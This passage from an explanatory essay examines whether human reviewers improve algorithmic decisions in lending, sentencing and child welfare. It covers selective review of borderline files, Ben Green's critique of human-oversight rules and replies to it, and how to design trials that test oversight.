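Errors are rarely spread evenly across applications. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications are close to the cut-off and contain 60 of the 100 errors. Suppose also that the officer catches 40 percent of errors and changes 5 percent of correct decisions to wrong ones, both among these 200 applications and among the other 800.

| Files reviewed | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net effect |
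|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 45 | 5 more errors |
| Only the 200 near the cut-off | 24 | 7 | 17 fewer errors |

Leaving 800 files alone makes the officer's review useful instead of harmful. It also gives her five times as long for each remaining file, which should help her catch more than 40 percent of the errors.

Many lenders already work this way to some extent. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes a process in which risk analysts review unclear cases and can consider things the algorithm overlooks, such as a temporary drop in income while the applicant is on parental benefits, or property that could serve as security.

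The bank should send an officer the files with scores near the cut-off, and also any file where documents contradict the data, the applicant has a short credit history or she disputes an entry. Choosing files only by their distance from the cut-off would miss errors that produce a very bad score. For example, a stranger's default on an applicant's file may put her far below the cut-off.

The main obstacle is legal, since decisions on the 800 unreviewed applications would be solely automated. A bank in the EU would need an exception for them, even if reviewing all 1,000 applications produced more errors.

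### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on how governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for meaningful human input. He argues that all of them assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't.

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad tools acceptable. An agency can admit that its algorithm makes mistakes and introduce it anyway, since an official has the final say. When something goes wrong, the official can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's failure. In Green's example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he himself had put the system's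 error rate at 96 percent.

Green would rather have the agency improve an algorithm or stop using it than rely on frequent overrides, and he thinks the agency should add anything essential that the algorithm leaves out. He finds the Wisconsin court's reasoning in Loomis circular. COMPAS can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in using it if it may only support a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway.

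He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, he thinks the algorithm's role should depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is in tests.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
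| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to show that the people can oversee it. The agency would start with quick experiments on laypeople, then test officials in a simulated setting, and keep monitoring after launch. Until it has evidence, everyone should assume the oversight won't work. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

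### Replies to Green

The evidence is more mixed than Green's general conclusion suggests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied Allegheny County, where an algorithm estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home, and found that staff overrode many of the erroneous scores, as Green acknowledges. The lending studies by Lu and by Costello and colleagues also found that human judgement helped. These results don't undermine Green's proposal, because a county or bank with good reviewers could pass the test he wants.

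His advice to fix the algorithm works best for common omissions. If a credit score ignores savings, adding them to the model is better than asking loan officers to correct for them one file at a time. The advice works less well for facts that are important but rare. Developers are unlikely to add a variable for applicants whose largest client went bankrupt last month, but an officer can quickly understand that situation.

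The Loomis dilemma is also less strict than it looks, because a score can change some sentences without determining them, as when a judge is torn between probation and a short prison term. But Green is right that a court can't welcome this influence and then uphold the sentence on the ground that the score made no difference.

Oversight may also have purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects it with a broader sense of fairness that includes accountability and empathy. A prisoner may reasonably want a person to hear him and take responsibility for refusing parole, even if an algorithm would make just as few mistakes. This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but it doesn't entitle a parole board to claim that the person makes a faulty score safe. The person also needs the power to change the decision, or she can't really take responsibility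 for it.

A stricter standard for algorithms could also keep bad human decisions in place. Suppose people alone make 150 errors per 1,000 files, the model alone makes 100, and the model with a reviewer makes 105. An agency that spends years testing the model before using it continues to make 150 errors per 1,000 files in the meantime. Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its procedures in other ways. He also demands evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions, and the model with a reviewer would meet that demand by reducing errors from 150 to 105. Only a test that includes the model alone would show that the reviewer adds five errors.

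### Testing oversight as a whole

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways a person can do this, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A bank should decide which of these it expects from its loan officers, because each requires a different test. For the third, it needs to know how the officers alone, the model alone and the two together perform on the same files.

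They also divide oversight into layers. One person checks individual results as they appear, another looks for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained, and a third checks compliance with rules and contracts. This partly provides the institutional responsibility Green wants, but it omits his requirement of public approval.

The length of a test also matters, because an algorithm's effect may change as people get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) deals with such changes and distinguishes between trials that randomise single decisions, individual decision-makers and whole groups of them. Randomising by officer prevents what an officer learns from scored files from affecting her own decisions on unscored ones. Randomising by branch also prevents officers from passing on what they learn to colleagues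 in the same branch who work without scores, but the bank then needs many more officers or branches for a clear result.

A bank also has to repeat the test when it changes the model, because a better model leaves the same officer fewer errors to correct.
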